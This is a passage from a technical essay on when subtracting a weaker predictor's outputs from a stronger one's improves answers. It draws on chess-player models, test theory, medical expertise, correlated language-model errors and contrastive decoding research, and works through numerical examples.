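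The contrast corrects 6 answers and makes 10 correct ones wrong, so the score drops to 76. A smaller step hardly helps, because no answers change below λ = 0.13 and all 10 new errors are already present just above 0.14.

This contrast still points toward the right answer on 76 of the 100 questions and adds an average of 1.1 to the log-odds of the right answer. That average is a poor guide to the close calls, because nearly all of it comes from the 70 questions in the first two rows, which the expert already had right and where extra confidence cannot raise the score.

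The two scores alone don't determine whether the contrast helps, either. If six of the ten questions in the third row were in the first instead, the expert would still score 80 and the novice 60, but the contrast would raise the score to 82. Anyone judging a contrast on discrete answers needs to know how the two sources' answers overlap, question by question.

### How experts and novices differ among people

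A model that accurately predicts the choices of people at one skill level can do poorly on people at another. In *Predicting and Understanding Human Action Decisions During Skillful Joint-Action via Machine Learning*, Auletta, Kallen and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on recordings of a game in which pairs of players herd four virtual animals into a pen. The networks used one second of play to predict which animal, if any, a player would be chasing about 0.6 or 1.3 seconds later. They were right about 95% of the time for players of the skill level they were trained on. Networks trained on experts predicted novices' choices only 40.7% of the time at the shorter interval and 37.7% at the longer one, while networks trained on novices predicted experts' choices 57.7% and 58.1% of the time.

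The novices were following a different policy from the experts. If they had only been careless experts, no model could have predicted them so well. The expert and novice models also ranked the importance of their inputs in almost unrelated ways. The expert models gave most weight to each animal's distance from the player's partner, while the novice models more often gave most weight to its distance from the player.

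This is only indirect evidence about errors, because Auletta and colleagues did not score the choices as right or wrong and used only successful rounds. They studied only three pairs of experts. They also drew the training and test samples at random from the same rounds, which probably inflates the 95% figure.

Chess offers choices with known best answers, and researchers have studied how knowledge can mislead players. In the Einstellung effect, a familiar solution keeps them from finding a better one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, gave strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked for the shortest win. One way was the "smothered mate", a five-move pattern that young players learn early, and the other was a less familiar mate in three. All the grandmasters found the three-move mate, along with 50% of the International Masters, 18%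 of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters. Everyone who missed it found it later, in a slightly changed position that ruled out the smothered mate.

Candidate Masters, who are about three standard deviations above the average rated player, did no better when the familiar solution was present than average players did when it was absent. Twelve other experts who saw both solutions expected 59% of Candidate Masters to find the shorter one.

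The experiment doesn't show that only experts make this error, because the weaker players never saw this position with the smothered mate available and might not have beaten the Masters on it. Among the players who did see it, stronger players were less drawn to the familiar solution, which is the pattern expected when novices make a larger version of the experts' error. If the success rates are treated as probabilities, with International Masters as the expert and Masters as the novice, λ = 1 raises the share for the shorter mate from 50% to 82%.

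Two further experiments by Bilalić and colleagues also found that stronger players resist better. On four more ordinary positions, International Masters and grandmasters found the best move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. On a harder strategic problem, four of five grandmasters succeeded and all seven weaker players failed.

The result is less favourable over a wider range of skill. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. When the familiar move was good but not the best, 8 players in each group chose it. Because both groups made this error equally often, subtracting the novices' choices from the experts' would not count against the move. When the familiar move was a blunder, some novices chose it but no expert did, so the subtraction would correctly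 count against it.

More knowledge sometimes makes people perform worse. Bilalić and colleagues describe a study in which waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than others at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. In another, people who knew more about baseball did worse on word puzzles with misleading baseball associations. Bilalić and colleagues object that these tasks lie outside the domain in which the participants were experts. That is a fair defence of expertise, but it is less reassuring for someone using the contrast between expert and novice predictions, because real questions often fall at the edge of what an expert knows.

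Such cases also occur inside the experts' own domain. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) examined positions from online chess games with at most six pieces left, for which computers have worked out the result of every move. Stronger players blundered less overall, but in several of the most common positions they blundered more often than weaker players, even though they had a forced win.

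### How often language models make the same mistakes

Far more data exist for language models, because thousands of them have answered the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, provide figures that fit the expert-novice case closely. They paired weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with strong ones of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks. After training on correct labels, the strong models were right on 86.3% of questions and the weak ones on 79.2%. At least one of the two was right on 89.2%. The rest follows by subtraction:

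| | Weak model right | Weak model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model right | 76.3% | 10.0% |
| Strong model wrong | 2.9% | 10.8% |

If the models failed in unrelated ways, the weak model would be right on about 79% of the questions that the strong model gets wrong. It was right on only 21% of them, so the two models share most of the strong model's errors, and these are at least candidates for correction. But the contrast can also make answers wrong on the 76.3% of questions that both models get right. If it did so on one in seven of those, the loss would cancel the gain from correcting every shared failure.

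When two models are both wrong, they may choose different wrong answers, which makes a correction less likely. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often wrong answers coincide in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Across 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions mostly had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

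More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models. A novice closer to the expert shares more of its mistakes, which is the trade-off Tao and colleagues faced in *EpiCoDe*. According to Kim, Garg and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation above average in accuracy would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. That falls to 58% if one model is a standard deviation above average and the other is one below.

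Measurements from 2026 also show heavy overlap:

- In one text-labeling task in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), 52% of the documents that either of two models mislabeled were mislabeled by both, on average. Unrelated errors would have given 13%.
- On Colombian law, the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).
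- On numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of about 0.65 between different models' errors, after limiting the influence of extreme items.

A correction requires the novice to share the expert's mistake and to hold it more strongly. There is less evidence on the second condition. *CritICL* (2026) found that weak and strong models of the same family have similar failure profiles, with rank correlations of 0.91 for Qwen models and 0.88 for Llama models. This is consistent with the novice's errors being larger versions of the expert's, but the profiles only measure how common each type of failure is, and two models can make the same types of mistake on different questions.

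Confident shared mistakes are especially hard to correct. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models often chose the same wrong option on difficult science questions, with average confidence of about 0.85 and 0.78. The sample was small, and one comparison had only 12 shared mistakes. If these figures were probabilities with only one alternative answer, subtracting Claude's predictions from GPT-4.1's would strengthen the mistake. Subtracting GPT-4.1's from Claude's would correct it only at a contrast strength above 2.7, which would put many right answers at risk.

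The questions that only the weaker model gets right also tend to cluster by topic. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared models of different sizes within four families that answer questions about images. Each comparison was between two sizes on one topic, and in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly. Only 133 of these differences were statistically significant by the usual test, even before correcting for the number of comparisons, so some are probably due to chance.

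The largest gaps are hard to dismiss. On 150 jigsaw questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was right 44 times when one with 32 billion was wrong, and the reverse happened 11 times. On 71 questions about basic economics, only the smaller of two Gemma models was right 31 times, and only the larger was right 3 times. Someone who chose the larger model as the expert because of its overall score would be subtracting the better model's predictions on these topics. The later section on image generators describes a similar failure, in which the two models are corrupted in different ways.

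Unrelated failure is thus the exception among language models, at least on multiple-choice tests, but on particular topics it can be the rule.

### What to do when the sources know different things

When a novice's errors are independent of the expert's, the novice's support for an answer should count in its favour rather than against it. Suppose both sources are well calibrated, so that answers given with 80% probability are right 80% of the time. Suppose also that they rely on separate evidence and that the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the combined log-odds are then the sum of the two sources' log-odds. If the expert gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and the novice gives it 0.8, the combined odds are 2.7 to 1 in its favour, whereas the contrast at λ = 1 gives odds of 9 to 1 against it. Averaging the log-odds with equal weights always picks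 the same answer as adding them, and on the 100-question test above it scores 80, the same as the expert alone.

Averaging can do much more when there are many sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained GPT-2 on paragraphs from simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert had false beliefs about a random subset of the facts, independently of the others. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, because experts who knew a fact gave the same answer while the independent errors were spread across different wrong answers.

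That advantage disappears when the errors coincide. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

Choosing a source by topic works better when each source is reliable on a different subject. According to Abreu and colleagues, for a model trained on two sources to outperform both, each source must tend to supply more of the training data where it is the better of the two. For example, suppose one grader is right on 90% of science essays and 50% of history essays, and another is the reverse, so each is right 70% of the time overall. If each marks 80% of the essays in their strong subject, a model that reproduces their mixed answers is right 82% of the time. If they split both subjects evenly, the model is right 70% of the time.

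An exam board with labeler tags can go further and always use the tag of the grader who is stronger in the subject, which gives 90% in this example. In machine learning, choosing one model for each question is called routing. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found that no model led in every domain, and that much of the benefit of routing may come from broad distinctions such as mathematics versus programming.

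The potential gain from choosing a source for each question depends on the sources. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), a perfect choice of model for every question would have beaten the best single model by 11.4 to 37.2 percentage points on five benchmarks. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), which used recent reasoning models, the estimated gain was only 1.27 points. Part of the gain can be luck, since a question counts as correct whenever any model happens to guess the answer. But when *The Routing Plateau* used majority votes over ten responses from each model, most of the gain remained.

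A large gap also doesn't mean that anyone can close it. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) stresses that having predictors who are right on different questions doesn't show that a rule could pick the right one in advance. In *LLMRouterBench*, two leading routers scored below 25% on the 410 questions that tested whether they could find the only model that was right. A board therefore has better grounds for choosing graders by subject than for guessing who is right about each essay.

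If every source gives a wrong answer, choosing or voting among those answers can't produce the right one, but contrasting expert and novice predictions can still bring up an answer that no source ranked first. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed together on 3.3% of questions in one set and 3.0% in a harder one. In the first set, this was 30 times the rate predicted from the average correlation between pairs of models. Of the three methods, only the contrast could get those questions right, and only if the weaker models assign more probability to the mistake than the stronger ones do.

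## Second check: does each answer improve steadily with skill?

A contrast can correct an answer only if the expert leans toward the right answer more than the novice does. Nobody can check this on a new question, because the right answer isn't known yet. Users of a contrast usually know that the expert scored higher on past questions. To carry this over to a new question, they have to assume that the question is monotone, meaning that more skill never lowers the probability a predictor gives to the right answer.

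A higher average score does not mean that the answer to every question improves steadily with skill. Suppose the exam board only wants a pass or a fail. On 70 essays, senior graders give the right verdict 90% of the time and juniors 60%. On 30 essays in an unusual style, the seniors are right 20% of the time and the juniors 40%. Overall, the seniors are right 69% of the time and the juniors 54%. At λ = 1, the contrast raises the probability of the right verdict from 90% to 98% on the 70 essays, where most seniors were already right. On the other 30, where the board needed help, it lowers the probability from 20% to 9%.

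### What steady improvement adds

When a question has two possible answers, the direction of the contrast depends only on whether the expert or the novice gives the right answer a higher probability. The formula does not use sources with skill between theirs. The table shows the probability of the right answer at five skill levels for three invented questions, with the novice at level 1 and the expert at level 3.

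| Curve | Level 1 (novice) | Level 2 | Level 3 (expert) | Level 4 | Level 5 | Extrapolated, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Peaked before the expert | 30% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Falling | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The first two rows have the same novice and expert, so they give the same extrapolated prediction, and the contrast helps on both questions. The prediction matches the answer of a still better expert on the rising question but not on the peaked question, where a source at level 5 would be right 30% of the time rather than 70%. On the falling question, the prediction matches level 5 exactly, but level 5 is further from the truth.

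The choice of novice can also matter a lot on the peaked question. If the board used a level 2 source as the novice, the same expert would look worse than the novice, and setting λ = 1 would lower the probability of the right answer from 50% to 30%.

For a new essay, the board sees only the two predictions. Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance that a senior would pass the essay and a 30% chance that a junior would. If the essay deserves a pass, the seniors are right 50% of the time and the juniors 30%, which is the rising question. If it deserves a fail, the seniors are right 50% of the time and the juniors 70%, which is the falling question. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the board can conclude that the essay deserves a pass only by assuming that the question is monotone.

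If skill always made the right answer more likely, and the model predicted both groups accurately, the board could settle every pass-or-fail question from the direction of the difference alone, even where most seniors are wrong. That is a very strong conclusion to draw from an assumption, and in practice the rule is right only when the expert favors the right answer more than the novice does. In the previous section's invented test, the rule was right on 76 of 100 questions, while the expert answered 80 correctly. A moderate λ is less risky because it mainly affects close calls, but the direction still has to be right on those.

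To be safe when a question has more than two answers, the right answer's odds over each serious rival must rise with skill, not just its probability. Suppose novices give the right answer 40%, a tempting wrong answer 20% and the remaining answers 40%. Experts give them 42%, 50% and 8%, having learned to rule out the remaining answers but moved most of that probability to the tempting one. The right answer has become slightly more likely with skill, yet even a small λ lowers its probability, and λ = 1 cuts it to 26%.

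### Skill curves in test theory

Test designers have a well-developed theory of such curves, called item response theory. An "item" is a test question, and its item curve gives the probability of a right answer at each level of skill. A common formula for the curve is

log-odds of a right answer = a × (skill − b)

where b is the item's difficulty, the skill at which half of the answers are right, and a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the curve rises. Subtracting the novice's log-odds from the expert's leaves a × (expert's skill − novice's skill). The difficulty cancels, so under this formula the contrast points the right way on hard questions as well as easy ones, provided that a is positive.

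In the 1970s, the Dutch social scientist Robert Mokken showed that test designers can do a lot without assuming a particular formula for item curves. His model assumes that a single number describes a person's skill, that no item curve falls as skill rises, and that among people of equal skill, getting one item right makes getting another right no more or less likely. It follows that people who score higher on the other items in a test do at least as well, on average, on any given item. The exam board wants to make the same inference from past essays to a new one.

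However, test items are monotone partly because of how they are selected. When stronger candidates do worse on an item than weaker ones, test designers usually suspect a wrong answer key or a misleading question and remove the item. Nobody has done this screening for the questions that a board or a language model will meet in use.

Item curves often cross, but this need not be a problem. Suppose two items have difficulty 0 and discriminations of 0.5 and 2. At a skill of −1, people answer the first correctly 38% of the time and the second 12%. At a skill of 1, the figures are 62% and 88%. The second item goes from being the harder of the two to the easier, but both curves rise, so the contrast points the right way on both items and is four times as large on the second, measured in log-odds.

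The problem is worse when answers depend on several kinds of skill. Suppose that seniors know the subject better than juniors but have not studied the new marking guide. On three-quarters of the essays only subject knowledge matters, and the seniors are right 88% of the time and the juniors 50%. On the rest only the guide matters, and the seniors are right 50% of the time and the juniors 73%. More of either skill always helps, and the seniors are well ahead overall, at 79% to 56%. Yet on the quarter of essays where only the guide matters, setting λ = 1 lowers the probability of the right verdict from 50% to 27%. Ranking the expert above the novice is safe only if the expert is at least as good at every skill the question calls for.

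### Chess players and models of chess players

A chess player's rating (often called an Elo rating) summarizes their skill in one number. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* reports endgames that stronger players misplay more often than weaker ones, but these are easy to miss in averages. When the paper grouped positions by the share of legal moves that were blunders, the blunder rate in each group fell as ratings rose, and the curves were almost parallel.

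The exceptions appeared only in separate curves for exact positions that had recurred thousands of times. In several other such positions, the blunder rate stayed flat as ratings rose. An exam board that compares its seniors and juniors by topic could similarly overlook individual questions on which the seniors do worse.

Most chess positions occur too rarely for researchers to measure a curve for each one, so they estimate the curves with models that predict human moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks, each trained on players in a different 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each network predicted moves best for players rated near its own band.

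*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes the player's rating as an input. We can therefore change only the rating and keep the position fixed, much as the exam board can change only the labeler tag. *Maia-2* calls a position monotonic if the predicted probability of the correct move keeps rising with the rating. About 27% of positions were monotonic with the single network, compared with only about 1% with the nine separate networks.

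A contrast should point the right way on a larger share of positions than either figure suggests, because it compares only two levels, whereas this test requires a rise at every step. Maia-2 has eleven rating levels, and therefore ten steps. If each step had an 88% chance of being a rise, independently of the others, all ten would be rises on only 28% of positions. For the nine separate networks, the same rough calculation gives a chance of about 59% per step, not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

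The twentyfold difference in consistency also reflects the models more than the players, since both systems learned from games on the same website. Separately trained networks differ at random, and a small deviation in one of them is enough to break a rising sequence. The two systems are much closer on a coarser test, which counts the positions where the model's preferred move switches once from a worse move to the best one and stays there as the rating rises. Maia-2 did this on about 22% of positions, and the separate networks did it on 17%.

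In a single network, by contrast, neighboring ratings share nearly all of the computation, so the predictions tend to change smoothly with rating whether or not the players' moves do. Tang and colleagues say that they designed Maia-2 to encourage coherence without enforcing it. They consider volatile predictions unrealistic because, in their experience, players improve in small, consistent steps. That is probably true of most positions, but the common endgames in which stronger players blunder more are exceptions, and a model built for smoothness could miss them. The true share of monotone positions could be above or below 27%.

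The same caution applies to a grading model with labeler tags. If its predictions change smoothly from "junior" to "senior", the smoothness may come from the shared network, so the board needs essays with known marks to find out how the graders themselves differ.

### Is a modelled novice really a novice?

A low rating changes Maia-2's moves without removing much of what the network computes about the board. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat, from the network's internal states. The classifiers averaged about 96% accuracy, which hardly varied with the rating.

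They then looked at more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. In the lowest band (below 1200), it chose the best move 14.4% of the time. Retraining only the final layer, which turns internal states into moves, raised this to 82.8%. Training that layer only on states from the highest rating setting still gave 80.0%. So the information needed for good moves was mostly present at low ratings, but the network used it differently.

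The "novice" and "expert" predictions come from the same network with the same information, so the difference between them isolates what the network has learned to associate with ratings. But the modelled novice imitates a weak player's moves without reproducing the thinking behind them. Jiao and colleagues also chose positions where the predicted move changes from a blunder to the best move as the rating rises and never changes back, so their results cannot show how common such positions are.

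### Chess models at and above the top of their range

Extrapolation looks easy with Maia-3, the newest model in the series. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) represents a rating as a point on a straight line between two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and the other for an engine-level rating of 5000. It adapts this method from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), where the line runs from 500 to 3000. On such a line, 3200 is as far above 2600 as 2600 is above 2000, so entering a rating of 3200 extrapolates the input with λ = 1.

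The network's training data includes few games that show how to play there. Monroe and colleagues balanced the data across ratings from 600 to 2600, plus one group below that range and one above it, and the project's website, Maia Chess, advertises the same range. They report that Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves, a record, but they don't report how it plays when the rating is set above the human range, or in how many positions its output changes monotonically with rating.

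The other 2026 work on Maia-3, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026), also stays within the range. It raised the rating from 700 to 2500 in positions where one piece can attack the king and queen at once. The probability of the most tempting blunder fell by about a third where a bishop makes the double attack, and by more than half where a pawn, knight or rook does. A contrast needs errors to become less likely with skill, as they did here, but positions that offer such a strong move are a favorable sample.

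Litman also measured where in the network the computation takes place. At higher ratings, more of it happened in deeper layers, because deeper components contributed more while an early one contributed about as much as before. A higher rating therefore doesn't just strengthen one fixed process, which is a reason for caution about what a rating of 3200 would do.

Two experiments from 2024 come closer to testing play above the range. *Transcendence* (2024) trained models on games by players below a maximum rating, without giving the models any ratings. Some of these models played better than anyone in their data by concentrating on the most probable moves rather than using the contrast. This cancels separate mistakes, as it did for Abreu and colleagues' simulated experts.

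*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) used something much more like an expert-minus-novice contrast. It subtracted a direction associated with low-rated players from one associated with high-rated players, then added the difference to a chess model's internal states as the model played. The model's win rate against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess engine, rose only slightly in games from the normal starting position, but rose by up to 2.6 times in games that began with 20 random moves.

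The large gain probably came from restoring skill the model already had. After 20 random moves, a game looks like one between weak players, so a model trained to continue games will predict weak moves. A classifier that estimated ratings from the model's internal states labeled 99.4% of these games as low-skill. Adding the contrast pushed the model back toward strong play. In normal games there was less skill to restore, and the contrast added little.

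### The intermediate effect in medicine

Research on medical expertise provides a well-known example of a peaked curve. When people read a patient's case and then write down what they remember, advanced students and junior doctors often recall more than either beginners or experienced physicians. Psychologists call this the intermediate effect. Henk Schmidt and Henny Boshuizen attribute it to what they call encapsulation, in which doctors learn with experience to group many biological details under a few clinical concepts, such as sepsis, and no longer go through the details one by one.

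If the exam board's method were applied to such case summaries, with experienced physicians as the experts, it would push a summary toward more detail if the novices were beginners and toward less if they were advanced students.

The effect is weaker evidence against contrasts between diagnoses, because it mainly concerns how much people recall, and diagnostic accuracy in these studies generally rises with experience. However, in a 1988 study of X-ray reading, Alan Lesgold and colleagues found that on some films, third- and fourth-year residents did worse than first- and second-year residents, while experienced radiologists did better than both. On those films, a contrast that used senior residents as the expert and junior residents as the novice would have pointed away from the right diagnosis.

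### When an earlier copy has different faults

People who build contrasts for AI systems often create the novice by weakening the expert, for example by stopping its training early, making it smaller or limiting its computation. This guarantees a gap in quality, but the weakened system may make different kinds of mistakes from a real novice. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how many moves ahead Stockfish could search, the stronger versions were better at predicting the moves of players at almost every level. If a shallow search produced the mistakes of weak players, the shallow versions should have predicted those players best.

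*How to Guide Your Language Flow* (Dilip, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much it can matter when in training the novice was saved. The paper studies text diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a whole passage over many steps, rather than writing one word after another. The expert is a fully trained model, and the novice is a checkpoint, a copy saved earlier in the same training run. Karras and colleagues introduced this method, called autoguidance, for images.

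Dilip and colleagues trained two kinds of diffusion model and tracked the word variety and perplexity of the text the models generated. Perplexity here measures how poorly GPT-2 Large, an older language model, predicts that text. Lower perplexity usually indicates more fluent writing, but repetitive text also scores low.

The models did not improve steadily. Early in training they repeated the same phrases, so both variety and perplexity were low. Variety then climbed steeply and perplexity rose with it. After that, perplexity fell gradually as the writing improved.

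Only checkpoints from before the climb worked as novices. Every later checkpoint made the guided text collapse, even though they were more similar to the expert. In image generation, a checkpoint from 30,000 steps into a run of 100,000 is a reasonable novice. In both text models, that point comes well after the climb, which may be why earlier attempts to use the method for text failed.

Dilip and colleagues suggest that guidance works by pulling the text away from the repetitive state. On this account, a checkpoint from before the climb has a stronger form of the expert's own tendency to repeat itself. A later checkpoint has lost most of this tendency and writes varied but less coherent text, so moving away from it could push the expert back toward repetition. This explanation fits the results, but Dilip and colleagues also say that nobody fully understands why guidance works.

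Making a model smaller did not reliably produce a useful novice either. When Dilip and colleagues trained a separate single-layer model, it could barely guide the larger one. They had more success with a small network that predicted from the expert's internal state after the first layer. At a fixed level of variety, these novices lowered the perplexity of the team's largest model of one type from 38 to 23.

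These measures of fluency and variety are weak evidence of truth. But Dilip and colleagues also tried such a novice on multiple-choice questions, with a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model. Accuracy improved on all six tests, by 16.8 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and by 1.4 on SIQA, which covers social situations. They also changed how they scored the answers, so the contrast may not account for all of the gain.

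## Third check: are log-probabilities linear in skill?

Even when answers improve steadily with skill, predicting how a source better than the expert would answer also requires assuming that log-probabilities keep changing linearly as skill rises.

### The log-linear skill model

Give every source a skill level s, and suppose that each possible answer follows the rule

log-probability = baseline + s × skill slope − N(s)

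Each answer has its own baseline and its own skill slope. N(s) is the same for every answer and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the differences between slopes matter, because adding the same number to all of them changes only N(s).

Put the novice at skill 0 and the expert at skill 1. The novice's log-probability for an answer is then baseline − N(0), and the expert's is baseline + slope − N(1). Leaving out the N terms, the contrast formula gives

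(1 + λ) × (baseline + slope) − λ × baseline = baseline + (1 + λ) × slope

The omitted terms are the same for every answer, and renormalising replaces them with N(1 + λ). The result is exactly the prediction of a source at skill 1 + λ.

The proof is sound, but predictions from one novice and one expert can't test its assumption that log-probabilities are linear in skill. A straight line passes through any two points, so the model fits every possible pair of predictions. Detecting a curve requires predictions from a third source.

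Whether log-probabilities are linear in skill also depends on how we number the skill levels. If a question has two answers and the right one becomes steadily more likely with skill, we can always choose a numbering that makes its log-odds a straight line. The model assumes that a single numbering does this for every answer to every question.

### Where the lines lead

As λ grows, the answer with the largest ratio of expert to novice probability takes over. In this model, that is the answer with the largest skill slope, so unlimited amplification is safe only if the true answer has the largest slope. This condition is stronger than requiring the question to be monotone, because a right answer can become more likely with skill while a wrong answer's log-probability rises faster.

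At any λ, an answer's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its slope minus the average slope of all answers, weighted by their current extrapolated probabilities. Raising λ shifts probability toward answers with larger slopes, so the average keeps rising. If a right answer doesn't have the largest slope, its probability may rise at first, but the average eventually exceeds its slope, and its probability falls from then on.

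Suppose graders can give an essay a fail, a pass or a distinction, and the essay deserves a pass. Junior graders almost never award distinctions, while senior graders occasionally do.

| Verdict | Novice | Expert | Expert ÷ novice | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (correct) | 60% | 75% | 1.25 | 77% | 73% | 47% | 19% |
| Distinction | 1% | 5% | 5 | 10% | 19% | 51% | 81% |
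| Fail | 39% | 20% | 0.51 | 13% | 8% | 2% | 0.3% |

The seniors consider a pass 15 times as likely as a distinction. Each unit of λ multiplies the odds of a distinction against a pass by 5 ÷ 1.25 = 4, so the two become equally likely when 4^λ = 15, at λ of about 1.95, and beyond that the distinction is more likely. The damage starts well before then, because the probability of a pass peaks at 77% near λ = 0.4 and is lower than the seniors' own 75% once λ exceeds about 0.8.

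Both groups rank the right verdict first, and the seniors favor it more strongly than the juniors, but a large extrapolation step gives the wrong verdict. If log-probabilities were linear in skill here, extremely skilled graders would award this essay a distinction. More plausibly, the relationship is curved, and better graders would still put the chance of a distinction near 5%.

### Right answers with the wrong confidence

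Extrapolation can miscalibrate the probabilities without changing accuracy. Suppose that for each of 100 essays, the model gives an 80% chance that a senior would pass it and a 60% chance that a junior would, and that 80 of the essays deserve a pass. At λ = 1, the extrapolated probability of a pass is 91%. Every verdict stays the same, so accuracy is still 80%, but the confidence is 11 points too high. That matters if the board uses these probabilities to decide which essays need a second reading.

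*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding by Extrapolating the Probabilities* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the language model Qwen1.5 in which accuracy rose while perplexity got worse. Perplexity here is higher when the model gives the right answer less probability. The researchers subtracted the predictions of a model with half a billion parameters from those of one with 4 billion. On questions about social situations, accuracy rose from 59.0% to 63.6%, but perplexity worsened from 7.08 to 7.15. Perplexity worsened on all six question sets, while accuracy stayed level or rose on the five for which it was reported. Their version of the formula also flattens the probabilities somewhat, which may explain part of the worsening in perplexity.

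### The choice of scale decides the answer

A contrast is the difference between two predictions on some scale, and the choice of scale can greatly change the result. For the essay above, the novice's probability of a pass is 0.60 and the expert's is 0.75.

| Scale | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a pass | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Logarithm of the probability of not passing | 0.84 | 0.90 |
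| Log-odds of a pass against everything else | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Log-probabilities of all three verdicts | 0.73 | 0.47 |

A probability of 1.05 is impossible, which rules out the plain probability scale for this step. The other results are valid probabilities, and the two predictions alone don't show which is best. The last two rows differ only in whether the board treats "distinction" and "fail" as separate verdicts or as one. Combining them hides the rapid rise of distinctions, so the danger no longer appears in the calculation.

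Numerical estimates have the same problem. If a novice estimates that a repair will cost $400 and an expert estimates $200, extrapolating with λ = 1 gives $0 on a dollar scale but $100 on a logarithmic scale. The right scale is the one on which predictions change linearly with skill. Which scale that is depends on the sources and has to be measured.

### Imitating a larger language model

For language models, Chang and colleagues used the logarithm of model size as the measure of skill. They worked with logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. A logit equals a log-probability plus a constant shared by all tokens, so the proof above carries over. Their version of contrastive decoding is

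contrast score = expert logit − (1/T) × novice logit

where T is the novice's temperature, a number that flattens its probabilities when it is above 1. The theorem assumes that T is above 1 and that every token's logit is a linear function of log size. Rearranging the score gives

(1 − 1/T) × [expert logit + (1/(T − 1)) × (expert logit − novice logit)]

The part in square brackets is the usual extrapolation with λ = 1/(T − 1). The factor in front flattens the probabilities without changing the order of the tokens. So the contrast ranks tokens exactly as a larger, hypothetical model would, and that model's size is

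expert size × (expert size ÷ novice size)^λ

Chang and colleagues' main experiments subtracted a Pythia model with 70 million parameters from one with 6.9 billion. For the temperatures they tried, the formula implies these sizes:

| T | λ | Size of the imitated model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11.5 billion |
| 4 | 0.33 | 32 billion |
| 2 | 1 | 680 billion |
| 1.33 | 3 | 6,600 trillion |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

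The large figures are a good reason not to take the assumption literally. On a set of science questions, the contrast raised accuracy from 69.2% to 69.9% at the best strength, while the real 12-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 71.9%.

Model size is also an imperfect measure of skill. On most of Chang and colleagues' question sets, the 13-billion-parameter OPT model gave the right answers less probability than the 6.7-billion-parameter one did.

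The theorem explains why the two models usually come from the same family. If they trained on different text, the contrast would exaggerate that difference as well as the difference in skill. Chang and colleagues give the example of a novice that mentions Biden more often than the expert does. The contrast would then favor "Trump", even in a sentence about who was president from 2020 to 2024.

But the theorem does not cover every use of contrastive decoding. Li and colleagues set T to 0.5 in their experiments with GPT-2, which makes λ equal to −2. Under the log-linear model, this score ranks tokens in the reverse order of a source as far below the novice as the novice is below the expert. The experiments therefore worked for some reason other than imitating a larger model.

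### Obvious blindness

When an answer is so easy that even the novice gives it a high probability, the expert can raise that probability only slightly, so the contrast gives the answer a low score. Chang and colleagues call this "obvious blindness". In their example, a question's clues point to bees. Both the small model and the large one find "Bees", but only the large one gives "Invertebrates" more than a very low probability. The contrast therefore ranks "Invertebrates" first, although many invertebrates cannot fly and so don't fit the clues.

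Their plot for the phrase "President of the United States Joe Biden" shows the same failure on ordinary text. Both models predict each next word well, but at T = 1 the contrast gives the correct words probabilities close to zero. At T = 2 the probabilities are higher but still far too low.

In the skill model, the probability of an obvious answer has little room to rise. It may be 98% for the novice and 99% for the expert, a ratio of 1.01. A rare answer can go from one in a million to one in a thousand, a ratio of 1,000. At λ = 1 the two answers score about the same, and at any larger λ the rare one scores higher. The contrast therefore depends heavily on probabilities so small that a slight error in the novice's estimate changes the ratio enormously.

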